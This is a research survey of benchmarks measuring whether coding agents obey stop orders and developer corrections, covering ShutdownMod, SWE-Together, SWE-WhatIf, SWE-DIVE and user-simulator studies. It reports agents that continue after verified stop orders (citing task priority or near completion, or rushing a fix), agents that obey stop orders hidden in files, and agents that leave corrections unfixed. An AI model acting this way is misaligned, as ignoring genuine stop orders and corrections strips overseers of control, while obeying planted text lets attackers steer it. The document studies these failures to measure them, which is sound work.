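Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested seven newer models on a much larger scale, with 63,000 tests in all. They inserted one of six stop orders at various points in recorded runs from SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and *SWE-chat* (real coding sessions), then logged each model's response.

In the main experiment, the agent could have the order's digital signature checked to confirm that it came from a trusted operator. The models failed to comply in 3.6% of the Terminal-Bench 2 tests, 1.4% of those based on *SWE-chat* and 0.8% of those based on SWE-bench Verified. These rates are far below those for the two OpenAI models in the server check, but the tasks, wording and scoring differ, so the gap isn't a measure of how much models have improved.

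The signature check made a large difference for some models. Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without it, with the stop order sent as ordinary text with no proof of its source. In another set, they hid a stop order in a file or query result that the agent read during its task. The agent was supposed to ignore this order, because such text may come from an attacker. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench 2.

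| Model | Failed to comply, check available | Failed to comply, no check | Obeyed a hidden order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

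Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored a genuine order, but it also obeyed most of the hidden ones. Fable 5 and Qwen 3.8 27B almost never obeyed a hidden order, but they often ignored genuine ones they couldn't verify. A model's rate of stopping is therefore hard to interpret without a test in which stopping is the wrong choice.

This also complicates Munirathinam's results. In the server check, an agent fails if it ignores a stop order in a command's output, but it might reasonably distrust that text. The runs with the order in the conversation are easier to interpret, because the agents acknowledged the order and continued anyway.

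Some agents in *ShutdownMod* confirmed the signature and still didn't comply, so distrust doesn't explain every failure there either. In about a quarter of the failures on *SWE-chat*, the agent said the task took priority, and in another 8% it claimed the work was nearly finished. When a message warned Kimi K3 about its budget and told it to stop immediately, it rushed to complete a fix. Another 18.5% of the failures on *SWE-chat* look more like a formatting problem, because the agent agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing.

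The software blocked any further commands, and Biyani and colleagues scored only the immediate response. The results therefore don't show how much damage an agent would have done before stopping, or whether one that agreed to stop would have stayed stopped.

None of these studies gave the same agent both kinds of message on the same tasks. That would be fairly easy, because Biyani and colleagues' method works with any recorded run. Researchers could take InterruptBench's first runs, insert a stop order at the 60% point where the extra detail now arrives, and compare how often each agent uses the detail with how often it stops.

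## Recorded coding sessions replayed with a simulated developer

InterruptBench's messages come from a language model imitating a customer. Recordings of developers working with coding agents contain real corrections of mistakes the agents made. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026), from a team at Meta, turns such recordings into a test. It gives a new agent the code and the opening request from a recorded session, and a language model then plays the developer.

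### What the filtering removes

The team started with 11,260 sessions from four public collections and kept 109, just under 1%.

| Collection | Contents | Sessions | Tasks kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataClaw | 32 datasets from volunteers | 2,228 | 29 |
| Pi-staging | 29 datasets of shared sessions | 2,397 | 23 |
| Hyperswitch | Work on a company's payment software | 784 | 9 |
| *SWE-chat* | Sessions with several coding agents | 5,851 | 48 |

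Fixed rules first filter out sessions with too few real user messages, no code changes, or no identifiable repository (a project's stored code and its history), as well as sessions in which the person wrote most of the final change. They also favour public, mature projects.

Next, a language model reads a summary of each remaining session and rejects those whose main result depended on something outside the repository, such as deploying software, managing other people's proposed changes or using a live service. Finally, an agent in an isolated environment restores the code to the right version, works out how to run its tests and writes the instructions for the simulated developer.

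The first stage drops many sessions in which developers finished the job themselves, which they may do after giving up on correcting an agent. The second stage removes work on live systems, where mistakes are hardest to undo. The tasks left for testing correction therefore lean towards sessions in which the agent did most of the work and any mistakes could be undone.

### Why a recording can't be read out to a new agent

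In a recorded session, every developer message after the first responds to something the original agent did. If the developer wrote, "Undo that commit, I hadn't reviewed it," a new agent that hasn't committed anything can't obey. If the new agent has made a different mistake, the recording contains no response to it. DeepMind's Standardised Test Suite avoided this problem by giving the instructor nothing to do after the takeover point.

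A language model could improvise the developer's side, but it might drift towards a different task, and the agents' results would no longer be comparable. As a compromise, Wu and colleagues let the original session determine what the simulated developer can ask for and in what order, but the timing of each request depends on what the new agent does.

### What the simulator takes in and what it can do

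The software calls the simulator once after each completed turn. A turn can be long, since a coding agent may read files, edit them and run tests many times before it hands control back.

The simulator's input has three parts. The first is a fixed set of facts from the recorded session, the same for every agent: what the developer wanted, the constraints they set, and the conditions under which they stepped in. The second is a summary of the turn that just ended, including the agent's actions, its message to the user, and its code changes. The third is a memory of earlier summaries and of the simulator's own decisions, including decisions to say nothing.

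It then picks one of five actions:

| Action | Meaning |
|---|---|
| NO-OP | Say nothing (the default) |
| QUESTION | Ask for clarification |
| REDIRECT | Steer the agent away from an unproductive approach |
| NEW-REQUIREMENT | Add a follow-up request |
| CHECK-EXTERNAL | Ask the agent to inspect something external |

Making silence the default should reduce the overtalking that Philipov and colleagues found in GPT-4. Silence still affects the agent, though, because after a NO-OP the software sends it a neutral prompt to continue, and it may find its own mistakes in that extra turn.

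The simulated developer also has little freedom in what it says. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) report in *SWE-WhatIf* that the simulated developer's instructions contain the real developer's later messages word for word, in their original order.

### One task at two checkpoints

In an invented example session, a developer asked the original agent to add a button that exports a shopping list as a spreadsheet file. The agent installed a new software library to do this, and the developer objected, "No new libraries, just write the file directly." Once the export worked, the developer asked the agent to include the quantities too. The simulator's fixed facts contain the goal and these two follow-ups, each with the condition that prompted it.

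A new agent gets the opening request. In its first turn, it adds a button that doesn't do anything yet and says it will write the export code next.

At the first checkpoint, the summary shows one changed file and no new library, so there is nothing to object to. The export doesn't work yet, so it is too early to ask for quantities. The simulator chooses NO-OP, and both follow-ups remain available.

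In its second turn, the agent gets the export working, but the code changes show that it has added a library. This meets the condition for the objection, so at the second checkpoint the simulator chooses REDIRECT and sends the developer's message about libraries. It records that it has used this message and leaves the request for quantities for a later checkpoint.

If the agent had written the file directly, the simulator would have had no reason to object and could have asked for the quantities straight away.

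### User Correction and Intent Coverage

A language model labels each message from the simulated developer, and a message can have several labels. A "correction" states that the work is wrong, incomplete or off track. A "nudge" only implies doubt, as in "Do we really need a library for this?" Other labels, which don't count towards the score, cover new requests, neutral checks, approval and background information. For each run,

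$$\text{UserCorrection} = N_{\text{correction}} + 0.2\,N_{\text{nudge}}.$$

A run with one correction and two nudges scores 1.4. The weight of 0.2 per nudge is a judgement call, and it makes five sceptical questions count as much as one flat objection.

A separate measure checks whether the simulator kept to the original session:

$$\text{IntentCoverage} = 0.7\,I_{\text{recall}} + 0.3\,I_{\text{precision}}$$

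I_recall is the weighted share of the original developer's requests that the simulator's messages convey. I_precision measures how much of their guidance stays within what the developer asked for. The combined score gives recall more weight because leaving out a request can change the task. A simulator that conveyed four of five equally weighted requests and kept half of its guidance in scope would score 0.71.

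The finished code is scored separately from both measures. Before any agent attempts a task, a language model writes a list of weighted goals for it. A judge, also a language model, later inspects the final code, runs tests where useful, and marks each goal as met or not. A run counts as solved if the goals it meets make up at least 85% of the total weight.

### Results for seven models

Wu and colleagues ran seven models twice on each of the 109 tasks, all in the same harness.

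| Model | Runs solved | Tasks solved in both runs | Mean score | User Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 52% | 0.801 | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 48% | 0.763 | 1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 46% | 0.755 | 1.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 42% | 0.735 | 1.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 35% | 0.729 | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 29% | 0.679 | 1.76 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 26% | 0.630 | 2.17 |

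Models that drew more corrections tended to solve fewer of their runs. Across the seven models, the correlation between User Correction and the share of runs solved is −0.92, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line decrease. Claude Opus 4.8 drew the fewest corrections and solved 63% of its runs, while MiniMax-2.7 drew the most and solved 40%. Wu and colleagues read the correlation as support for the intuition that a stronger agent needs less human pushback to reach the same outcome, although the outcomes here differed.

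The correlation is also based on only seven models, and even if they are treated as independent, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.54 to −0.99. Much of the pattern comes from the models at the top and bottom of the table. Without MiniMax-2.7, the correlation is −0.81. Among the four models ranked second to fifth, the two that solved more runs received slightly more correction.

The code from the original sessions gives a rough idea of the highest score an agent could expect. Of the 109 tasks, 93 have a recorded solution that the judge could score, and 73 of those (78%) passed. About 35% of the goals the recorded solutions missed concerned the agent's conduct, such as finding the cause of a bug before editing or explaining a change to the user. Final code can't show whether an agent did these things, so its score may not reveal whether the agent obeyed a correction such as "find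 the cause first".

### A low count is not obedience

User Correction measures how much the developer corrects an agent. It falls when the agent makes fewer mistakes, but it doesn't measure how the agent responds to each correction. Suppose one agent makes a single mistake and ignores the correction, while another makes four and fixes each as soon as the developer points it out. The first scores 1 and the second scores 4, although only the second accepted correction. An agent that never makes a mistake scores 0, and its response to correction remains unknown.

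An ignored correction may add little to the count. The simulator's memory is partly meant to prevent repeated messages, so the simulated developer may object only once. New kinds of mistake can also go uncorrected, because the recording contains no objection to them. When Kim and colleagues ran this simulator with other agents, 96.1% of the sessions included at least one turn in which the simulated developer passively accepted the work or told the agent to carry on. The results also showed no reliable advantage for an agent told to avoid the mistakes that the real developers had objected to.

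This makes the correlation of −0.92 less surprising, because an agent that writes better code gives the developer less to object to and also meets more of the goals. Objections and goals met would be negatively correlated even if every agent ignored every correction.

A direct measure of responsiveness would follow each correction to its result. For n corrections, the share resolved by the next turn is

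$$\rho=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{I}[\text{the agent's next turn removes the fault named in correction } i].$$

Checking again at the end of the session would show whether the repair lasted. SWE-Together's software summarises the code changes after every turn, so a judge could probably calculate this share from the existing replays.

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 64 software and research tasks in which a simulated user reports problems with submitted work, such as a customer whose card was charged twice. The eight strongest models fixed 45% of the reported problems in their next submission and another 15% in the one after that, and left the other 40% unfixed after both. The share fixed in the next submission ranged from 37.0% for GLM-5.3-Flash to 58.7% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

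In 84% of the cases that a model fixed in neither submission, the same model met the requirement when it had the full specification at the start, so lack of skill doesn't explain most of these failures. The most common failure was to repair the reported incident without finding the rule behind it. For example, an agent might refund a duplicate charge but leave the code that caused it in place. Counting corrections would not distinguish this partial repair from a complete one.

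*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FeatureLoop, a benchmark of 61 tasks whose requirements arrive in stages. When the code fails a test of anything requested so far, the simulated user reports the failure, up to twice per stage. Across twelve models, only 15.4% of the stages that failed at first became fully correct within those two attempts. This standard is strict because everything requested so far has to work, not just the part the user reported.

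The models rank differently by number of corrective messages than by repair rate. GPT-5.6 Sol received 1.89 corrective messages per task, the second-fewest, but repaired a comparatively small share of its failed stages. Grok 4.6 received 2.82, the second-most, and repaired the largest share. Grok 4.6 was also the most likely to break something that had already worked, so its good response to correction didn't always last.

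Even repair rates can give an unfair comparison between agents, because a strong agent avoids the easy mistakes and its remaining failures may be unusually hard to fix. A fairer comparison would give every agent the same faulty code and the same correction.

FeatureLoop also shows that a better final score with corrections doesn't prove that an agent accepted them. The twelve models completed 51.6% of tasks when the user only added requirements and 64.1% when the user also reported failures. Of the combinations of model and task, 119 failed in the first condition and succeeded in the second. In 57 of these, the user reported no failures in the successful run, which was separate from the failed one, so correction can't have caused the success.

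FeatureLoop includes a run in which the models get full information at the start. InterruptBench lacked such a run, and Liu and colleagues list it as missing from SWE-Together too. With full information at the start, the models completed only 40.3% of tasks. Getting the requirements in stages seems to have helped them, perhaps because they had several turns and could concentrate on one part at a time. The hypothetical Agent B, which would have done best with everything upfront, may not represent how agents perform on long coding tasks.

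### How closely the simulated developer follows the real one

Intent Coverage was between 0.70 and 0.72 for six of the seven models and 0.68 for GPT-5.5. Wu and colleagues take this narrow range as a sign that the simulator treated the models alike. Recall was between 0.71 and 0.74, so the simulator's messages left out more than a quarter of the original developers' requests by weight.

Some of these omissions are harmless and others can distort the test, but Intent Coverage doesn't distinguish between them. In the shopping-list example, an agent that never adds a library shouldn't hear the objection to libraries, yet the missing objection still lowers recall. Wu and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 scores lower for a similar reason, since a capable agent gives the simulated developer fewer reasons to speak. An omission can distort the test because the list of goals is fixed before the run,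 so an agent can lose marks for a requirement that the simulated developer never mentioned.

Precision was between 0.65 and 0.72, so a substantial part of the guidance went beyond what the original developer had asked for. Similar averages also don't guarantee similar treatment, because one agent may miss a minor request where another misses the central one. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) later introduced ten faults deliberately, and the measures they had adapted from SWE-Together detected only six.

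Wu and colleagues also tested whether people could tell the simulated developer from a real one. Four annotators saw pairs of sessions on the same task, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. The test covered 52 tasks and three of the models, which gave 156 pairs and 312 judgements. Annotators wrongly picked the simulated session 46% of the time (95% confidence interval 40.5% to 51.6%), compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

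Because the interval includes 50%, Wu and colleagues conclude that people generally couldn't tell the sessions apart. But the interval doesn't rule out a difference, since it also includes 41%, which would mean that annotators recognised the real developer 59% of the time. To show equivalence, researchers have to set a range of tolerable differences beforehand and check that the whole interval falls within it. This interval fits within 40% to 60% but not within 45% to 55%. It is also probably too narrow, since its width matches a calculation that treats all 312 judgements as independent, although they came from only four people and many concerned the same tasks.

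The simulator also had an advantage in this test. If its instructions contain the developer's own messages, annotators were often comparing a real person's words with the same person's words in another conversation, so the simulator could easily sound convincing. A test of correction depends more on whether the simulated developer notices the new agent's mistakes and objects at a sensible time, and a simulator can sound human without doing either.

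### A developer who waits for the end of the turn

The simulator can't interrupt an agent during a turn, which is the main limit Wu and colleagues acknowledge. In *SWE-chat*, a developer interrupted an agent during its turn when it started running installation commands instead of editing a README file. SWE-Together's simulated developer would have had to wait for the agent to finish and report back.

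SWE-Together therefore tests corrections but not interruptions. By the time a message arrives, the agent has already stopped by itself, so the results don't show whether it would break off a command, drop a half-finished plan or halt when told to. The delay also makes the simulated developer's correction harder for the agent to carry out than the real developer's early objection would have been, because stopping an installation after the first command is easier than removing everything the agent has installed and built on since.

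The simulated developer can't edit files, although a real one might fix a small error by hand and expect the agent to notice. It reads text and tool output but can't see the screen, so it would miss a button that works but covers half the page. Wu and colleagues add that the method suits tasks with clear goals and measurable results but covers open-ended work poorly.

### SWE-DIVE checks messages before sending them

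SWE-Together measures the simulator's faults after the session. In *SWE-DIVE*, Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu (2026) try to catch them before the agent reads the simulator's message. Their framework, from the University of Innsbruck and Microsoft, converts existing benchmark tasks, such as the bug reports in SWE-bench, into conversations instead of replaying recorded sessions.

The simulated user gets the full bug report and the reference solution. It divides the work into smaller steps and writes a request for the first one. After each turn, it reads the agent's reply and code changes, then writes the next message or ends the conversation. A second language model, the validator, checks that the list of steps covers the whole problem. It also checks that each message fits the bug report, the planned steps and the user's assigned role, and that the agent could act on it. If a message fails, the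 validator explains why, and the simulated user rewrites it until the validator approves.

The roles come from behaviour patterns observed in *SWE-chat*. The Expert Nitpicker keeps the same goal and makes precise corrections. The Vague Requester gives broad instructions and leaves most decisions to the agent. The Mind Changer reverses direction partway through, so its messages test changed requests more than corrections. But the agent must still pass the benchmark's original tests to succeed, so the goal can't change very far. In one sample conversation, the Mind Changer only asks for a different way to fix the same bug.

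Brehme and colleagues tried each role once on 11 tasks, using the coding agent OpenCode with Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model. In the baseline run, the agent got the full bug report and a single turn.

| Result, out of 11 tasks | Expert Nitpicker | Mind Changer | Vague Requester | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Passed all the tests for the bug | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Broke a test that had worked | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
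| Average turns | 3.27 | 3.36 | 2.73 | 1 |

Brehme and colleagues conclude that vague or changing requests lead agents to break more working code. This is plausible, but a difference of five tasks versus two, out of 11, could easily be chance, and the agent broke working code as often with the Expert Nitpicker's precise requests as with the vague ones. Single runs also vary a lot. The baseline agent solved one Django task that it failed with all three simulated users, and failed a task from another project that it solved with all three.

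The three sample conversations, all about the same bug in the astronomy software library Astropy, are more informative than the totals. The Expert Nitpicker tells the agent to move its code to another file and to undo an unrelated change to a settings file. The agent moves the code, but the settings file still differs from the original. The user objects again, and the agent restores the file. User Correction would count two correction messages here, while a measure of resolution would also show that one requested change took two attempts.

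In the Vague Requester's conversation, the agent's first reply contains the one-line fix from the reference solution. The user then asks whether the fix handles every combination and tells the agent to make sure. The agent rewrites much of the file, and ten of the 13 tests that used to pass now fail. An agent can therefore be too responsive and abandon a correct solution because the user sounds doubtful. SWE-Together would probably label such a message a nudge and add 0.2 to the agent's score, although the agent had made no mistake.

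The simulated user then approves the rewritten code with "Looks fine to me." It had the reference solution but no test results. Of the 22 failed runs with simulated users, 21 stopped before the ten-turn limit, so the simulated user apparently accepted unfinished or broken work in nearly all of them. The validator checks the steps and the messages, but Brehme and colleagues describe no check on the decision to stop.

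## Simulators built from real users' objections

Real developers often object to a coding agent's work. The first release of *SWE-chat*, in April 2026, contained about 6,000 coding sessions from more than 200 public software projects. Users pushed back after 39% of the agent's turns and interrupted another 5%. By September the collection had grown to almost 18,000 sessions, with pushback after 45.7% of turns and interruptions in another 4.5%. All these rates are for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which supplied most of the data.

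### What counts as pushback

*SWE-chat* distinguishes three kinds of pushback after a turn, plus interruptions during one. It gives the three kinds a single combined rate.

| Kind | Recorded example | Share of turns, September |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | The agent missed a data field that was already available, and the user pointed it out | 45.7% for the first three kinds together |
| Rejection | The user reverted work the agent had committed and asked for a completely different approach | |
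| Failure report | The agent announced a successful fix, and the user sent a screenshot of the feature still failing | |
| Interruption | The agent ran installation commands instead of editing the README file, and the user stopped it | 4.5% |

The session logs record interruptions directly, but a small language model assigned the other labels. On 100 messages that people had also labelled, the model agreed with them 79 times on whether the user was pushing back and 67 times on the exact kind of pushback. The true rate of pushback could be about 21 percentage points higher or lower if all the model's mistakes ran in one direction, but mistakes in both directions would partly cancel out.

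*SWE-chat* also uses the label "correction" more broadly than this report does. It includes users who supply missing context or change their minds, for example by deciding the agent should skip the tests after all. So the 45.7% doesn't measure how often the agent made a mistake.

Timing and subject matter both affect how often people object. The agent had just finished its planning stage in 14.7% of interruptions, although finishing that stage makes up only 0.1% of agents' actions. Many people evidently read the plan and stop the agent before it changes any code. User interface work was one of two topics with the highest pushback rate, 74%, and the other topic came mostly from a single project. Simulators that can't see the screen may therefore miss faults in the work users object to most often.

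### Why developers step in

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. In all, 57% said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. They gave these reasons for stepping in:

| Reason | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction | 65% |
| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
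| It changed more than they had asked for | 51% |
| It was about to modify files it shouldn't touch | 35% |
| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

A developer can raise any of the top three objections at the end of a turn, though some work will be wasted. The last two require interrupting the agent, because the objection is of little use once the agent has deleted the files.

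In the September data, about 91% of developers' recorded objections came after a turn had ended. A simulator that sends messages only between turns can therefore imitate most objections, but it leaves out the other 9%, which probably include many of the most urgent cases.

### Storing reasons instead of messages

SWE-Together's simulated developer works from the original developer's messages, so it has few relevant messages to send when a new agent does something unexpected. Kim and colleagues designed SWE-WhatIf to fix this. It extracts the reasons behind the original messages and writes new messages during the replay.

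The reasons go into what they call an intent model, which has three parts:

- **Intents** are outcomes or pieces of information the user wanted, such as a repaired bug.
- **Criteria** state what has to be true before an intent counts as satisfied.
- **Conditions** state when the user would raise an intent or drop it.

A coding agent drafts, reviews and revises the model in three runs, at a cost of about $3 per session. A typical session has six user messages, which become five intents with ten criteria. The rules are meant to keep the model from penalising a new agent for working differently from the original one. A criterion can require a particular method only if the user asked for it or explicitly accepted it, and it can't require a name that the original agent invented.

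During a replay, the simulator goes through three steps after each agent turn:

1. **Assess.** A language model judges which criteria the agent has met and which conditions now hold.
2. **Update.** Ordinary code changes the status of each intent. An intent is blocked until its conditions hold, open once the user could raise it, and raised once the user has done so. It can also be dropped, or abandoned if the agent makes no progress on it for four turns.
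3. **Respond.** A language model decides which intents to mention and writes the message. It imitates the user's habits, such as message length, capital letters and whether they say "please".

The simulator has no separate action for pushing back. An objection is simply a message about a criterion that the agent hasn't met.

### A replay of a small patch

In one recorded session, a developer wanted a command-line tool to print its help text when someone used a command incorrectly. The intent model contains four outcomes:

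| Outcome | When the simulated user can ask for it |
|---|---|
| The command prints its help text when it gets an argument without the required flag | From the opening request |
| The changes are on a new branch, a separate copy of the project's history | At any time |
| The agent reviews the changes and gives a verdict | Once the patch works |
| A short hint explains why the help text appears | Only if a review suggests it |

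A new agent wrote the patch, but its version also printed the help text when the flag was present. The simulated user asked it to fix this mistake, which wasn't in the recording. The agent then said it couldn't run the project's review command, so the simulated user told it to review the code itself. The agent didn't suggest a hint in its review, and the simulated user never asked for one. In another replay, the review included that suggestion, and the simulated user followed up.

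In the recording from the same example, the developer interrupted the agent, rejecting its first edit and telling it to create a branch before doing anything else. In the replay, the simulated user's first three messages don't mention the branch. The intent model kept the outcome the developer wanted but not the order of the steps, and the simulator had no way to stop an edit in progress.

Kim and colleagues do label interruptions when they analyse recordings. To choose where to start the replays in their user study, they had a language model sort each message into one of five groups: corrected, rejected, interrupted, redirected, or no pushback. Messages that add information the agent couldn't have had count as no pushback. *SWE-chat* would count some of these as corrections, so pushback rates from the two projects aren't directly comparable.

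### Does it object to the right agent?

The main test used 89 sessions in which the real user had pushed back at least once. For each session, Kim and colleagues replayed the work with two versions of the same agent. They told one to repeat the actions the user had objected to and the other to avoid them. A good simulator should make life easier for the second. They scored each replay as

$$\text{score} = s \times \frac{n_{\text{real}}+1}{n_{\text{sim}}+1},$$

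where s is the percentage of goals the agent met, n_real is the number of messages the real user sent after the opening request, and n_sim is the number the simulated user sent.

The table compares SWE-WhatIf with three other simulators. One gets only the list of intents and criteria. Another, adapted from the SWE-Interact benchmark, plays a busy colleague who reveals requirements one at a time. Similarity is a language model's rating, from 0 to 100, of how closely single replies match the real user's. The win rate is how often the agent that avoided the mistakes scored higher, with ties counting as half, so 50 means the simulator made no difference. The last two columns give the share of replays with at least one error of each kind.

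| Simulator | Similarity | Win rate | Asked for work the real user never requested | Let the agent carry on where the real user stepped in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of goals | 26.3 | 55.1 | 64.0% | 1.7% |
| Busy colleague | 35.0 | 50.6 | 70.2% | 3.4% |
| SWE-Together | 51.3 | 55.6 | 44.9% | 96.1% |
| SWE-WhatIf | 53.2 | 66.3 | 52.2% | 5.6% |

SWE-WhatIf was the only design in which the better-behaved agent won more tasks than the agent that repeated known mistakes by a statistically reliable margin (52 to 23, with 14 ties). This is good evidence that SWE-WhatIf's messages depend on what the agent does, although the worse agent still won about a quarter of the tasks.

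The similarity scores are less impressive. A score of 53 corresponds to about 3.1 on the judge's five-point scale. SWE-WhatIf's small lead over SWE-Together came mostly from style, since their content scores were 49.5 and 49.0.

The scoring formula also gives an agent a higher score when the simulated user fails to object to its mistakes. For example, an agent might meet 60% of the goals in a session where the real user sent five follow-up messages. If the simulated user also sends five, the agent scores 60. If the simulated user overlooks some faults and sends only two, the agent scores 120 for the same work. A low message count may therefore mean that the agent needed little correction or that the simulator failed to give it.

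Kim and colleagues also used the simulator to rank five models, and the order depended on how the user's requests arose. On 35 tasks where no request depended on events during the work, GPT-6 Sol came first. On the other 23, where the user might react to a failed test or a review suggestion, Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first and GPT-6 Sol came fourth. This suggests that some agents handle late requests better than others, though each model attempted each task only once.

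### Sixteen people and their simulated selves

In the user study, 16 people who use coding agents each provided one of their own recorded sessions. SWE-WhatIf built a simulated version of each person and replayed part of the session with three agents, for up to three turns each. Participants predicted how the agents would rank. They then read the replays without knowing which agent was which, marked each simulated reply, and ranked the agents again.

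They marked 49% of the replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Thirteen of the 16 agreed that their simulated self asked for things and reacted as they would. After reading the replays, 14 changed their ranking and 10 changed their first choice.

The study doesn't measure how often the simulator objected when the person wouldn't have, or failed to object when the person would have. The closest evidence of unwanted objections is that three participants said their simulated self kept insisting on something they would have let go. One simulated user kept asking for a live test after the agent had explained that it had no network access. The simulated users may have persisted partly because the simulator abandons a request only after four turns without progress, and these replays ended after three.

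The table of errors gives the best indication of how often the simulator failed to object. In 5.6% of replays, SWE-WhatIf at least once let the agent carry on where the real user had stepped in. It asked for extra work in 52.2%, but that work was often harmless, such as another run of the tests, so the figure doesn't mean that half of the replays contained an unjustified complaint. A language model assigned these labels too, and its agreement with one of the researchers was good but not perfect (a kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

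Participants could also more easily notice a strange message than a missing one, because they rated the simulator's replies and nobody asked them what they would have written. Only six of the 16 participants had replays that started from a message in which they had pushed back. A stronger test would ask participants to answer each agent turn before seeing the simulator's reply. Researchers could then count the objections that both made, that only the person made, and that only the simulator made.

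### Writing a verdict before the message

A user may notice a fault and not mention it. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, built simulators that record this difference. Before each message, the simulator writes a hidden assessment of the assistant's last response, with five parts:

- a thought in the first person
- a rating from 1 to 5
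- whether the assistant followed the instruction (yes, no or partially)
- a reaction (critique, praise or neutral)
- a summary of the feedback in a few words, if there is any

In one example, the simulated user wants help with a browser extension and the assistant produces faulty code. The hidden assessment gives it a 1 and notes the invalid format. The visible message contains only the word "error" and the text of the error message.

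If h is the conversation so far, z the hidden assessment and c the user's message, the simulator works in two stages:

$$P(z, c \mid h) = P(z \mid h)\,P(c \mid z, h).$$

The simulator first chooses an assessment, then a message that fits both the assessment and the conversation. A test could use the assessments to find moments when the simulated user was dissatisfied but said nothing.

Naous and colleagues took their training data from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT, and kept 135,901 conversations after filtering. The users had not written down their private assessments, so Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, inferred 238,636 of them from the logs. It labelled 14% of the users' reactions as critiques, 1% as praise and the rest as neutral. The team then trained three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model to produce the assessment first and then the message.

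They tested the simulators on 4,000 held-out conversations, chosen so that critiques were more common than usual. The next table shows how well each simulator's critiques coincided with those of real users, as measured by the same kind of F-measure as in the household-robot experiment. A simulator that objected at every turn would score about 54. The last two columns give the rank correlation between the simulators' ratings and those people gave in the 909 conversations from *SimulatorArena*.

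| Gemma 3 model | Timing, prompted only | Timing, trained on messages | Timing, trained with assessments | Human ratings, prompted only | Human ratings, trained with assessments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 57.3 | 72.1 | 69.3 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 12B | 67.1 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 27B | 72.4 | 73.8 | 69.9 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

Training on real conversations improved the timing of critiques, especially in the smaller models, but adding the hidden assessment made it slightly worse. Naous and colleagues attribute this to caution, because the simulators that wrote out their thoughts missed more of the real users' critiques. At the largest size, the simulator with assessments did worse than the same model with only a prompt. A 12B version that wrote only the rating scored 76.4, better than the full version. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with only a prompt, scored highest at 79.0, but it had also produced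 the labels and judged the replies, which may have helped it.

The hidden assessments brought the simulator's ratings closer to human ones, though the gain was statistically significant for the two smaller models but not for the largest. A correlation of about 0.4 is moderate, and it applies to whole conversations. Naous and colleagues compared the single rating people gave at the end with the average of the simulator's ratings for each turn. That average could match the human rating even if the simulator registered dissatisfaction at the wrong turns.

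Naous and colleagues also used the simulated user's ratings as the reward in reinforcement learning to train a small assistant. On a separate set of tasks, the share of requirements the assistant met rose from 28.8% to 41.4%. Using a separate judge to supply the reward raised the share to 41.1% and took more than twice the computing power. The results don't show whether the assistant became better at accepting correction, because the evaluation scored a single response to each task.

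### The right number of objections at the wrong moments

A much simpler way to make a simulator push back as often as people do is to write the rates into its prompt, which requires no training or intent model. For example, the simulator could be instructed to let about 55% of turns pass without pushback, correct the agent in 30% and report a failure in 7%. The total pushback rate would be close to the September figure in *SWE-chat*.

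However, a rate says nothing about which turns deserve an objection. Suppose an agent works for ten turns and makes mistakes in turns 2, 5, 6 and 9. The person watching corrects the first three and reports the last as a failure. A simulated user with target rates produces the same totals:

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent made a mistake | | yes | | | yes | yes | | | yes | |
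| Person | | correction | | | correction | correction | | | failure report | |
| Simulated user | correction | | | correction | | correction | | failure report | | |

Only one of the simulated user's four objections concerns a real mistake. The simulated user complains three times about work that was fine and leaves three mistakes unchallenged. A comparison of overall rates would still show a perfect match, because each row of messages contains three corrections, one failure report and six turns without pushback.

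If the simulator placed its four objections at random, it would hit 1.6 of the four mistakes on average. It would hit all four about once in 210 attempts, because there are 210 ways to choose four turns out of ten. A capable language model should do better than chance because it can read the conversation, but matching the rates doesn't show that it does.

When a simulated user objects to correct work, a test that counts accepted corrections can rank the worse agent higher. Suppose only one of the user's four objections is right. An agent that obeys all four gets a perfect score, even though it has changed three pieces of correct work. An agent that checks each objection and fixes only the real mistake scores 25%.

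Fixed rates also make agents look more alike than they are. The simulated user would object to 45% of an agent's turns whether the agent was flawless or failed every time. The rates also come from particular agents at a particular time, and in *SWE-chat* the rate of pushback after a turn changed by almost seven points between two releases.

Badly timed objections from simulated users are a problem in training as well as testing. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for training research agents by reinforcement learning with simulated humans in place of real ones. An agent trained with badly timed objections could learn to give in to any complaint, or to ignore them all.

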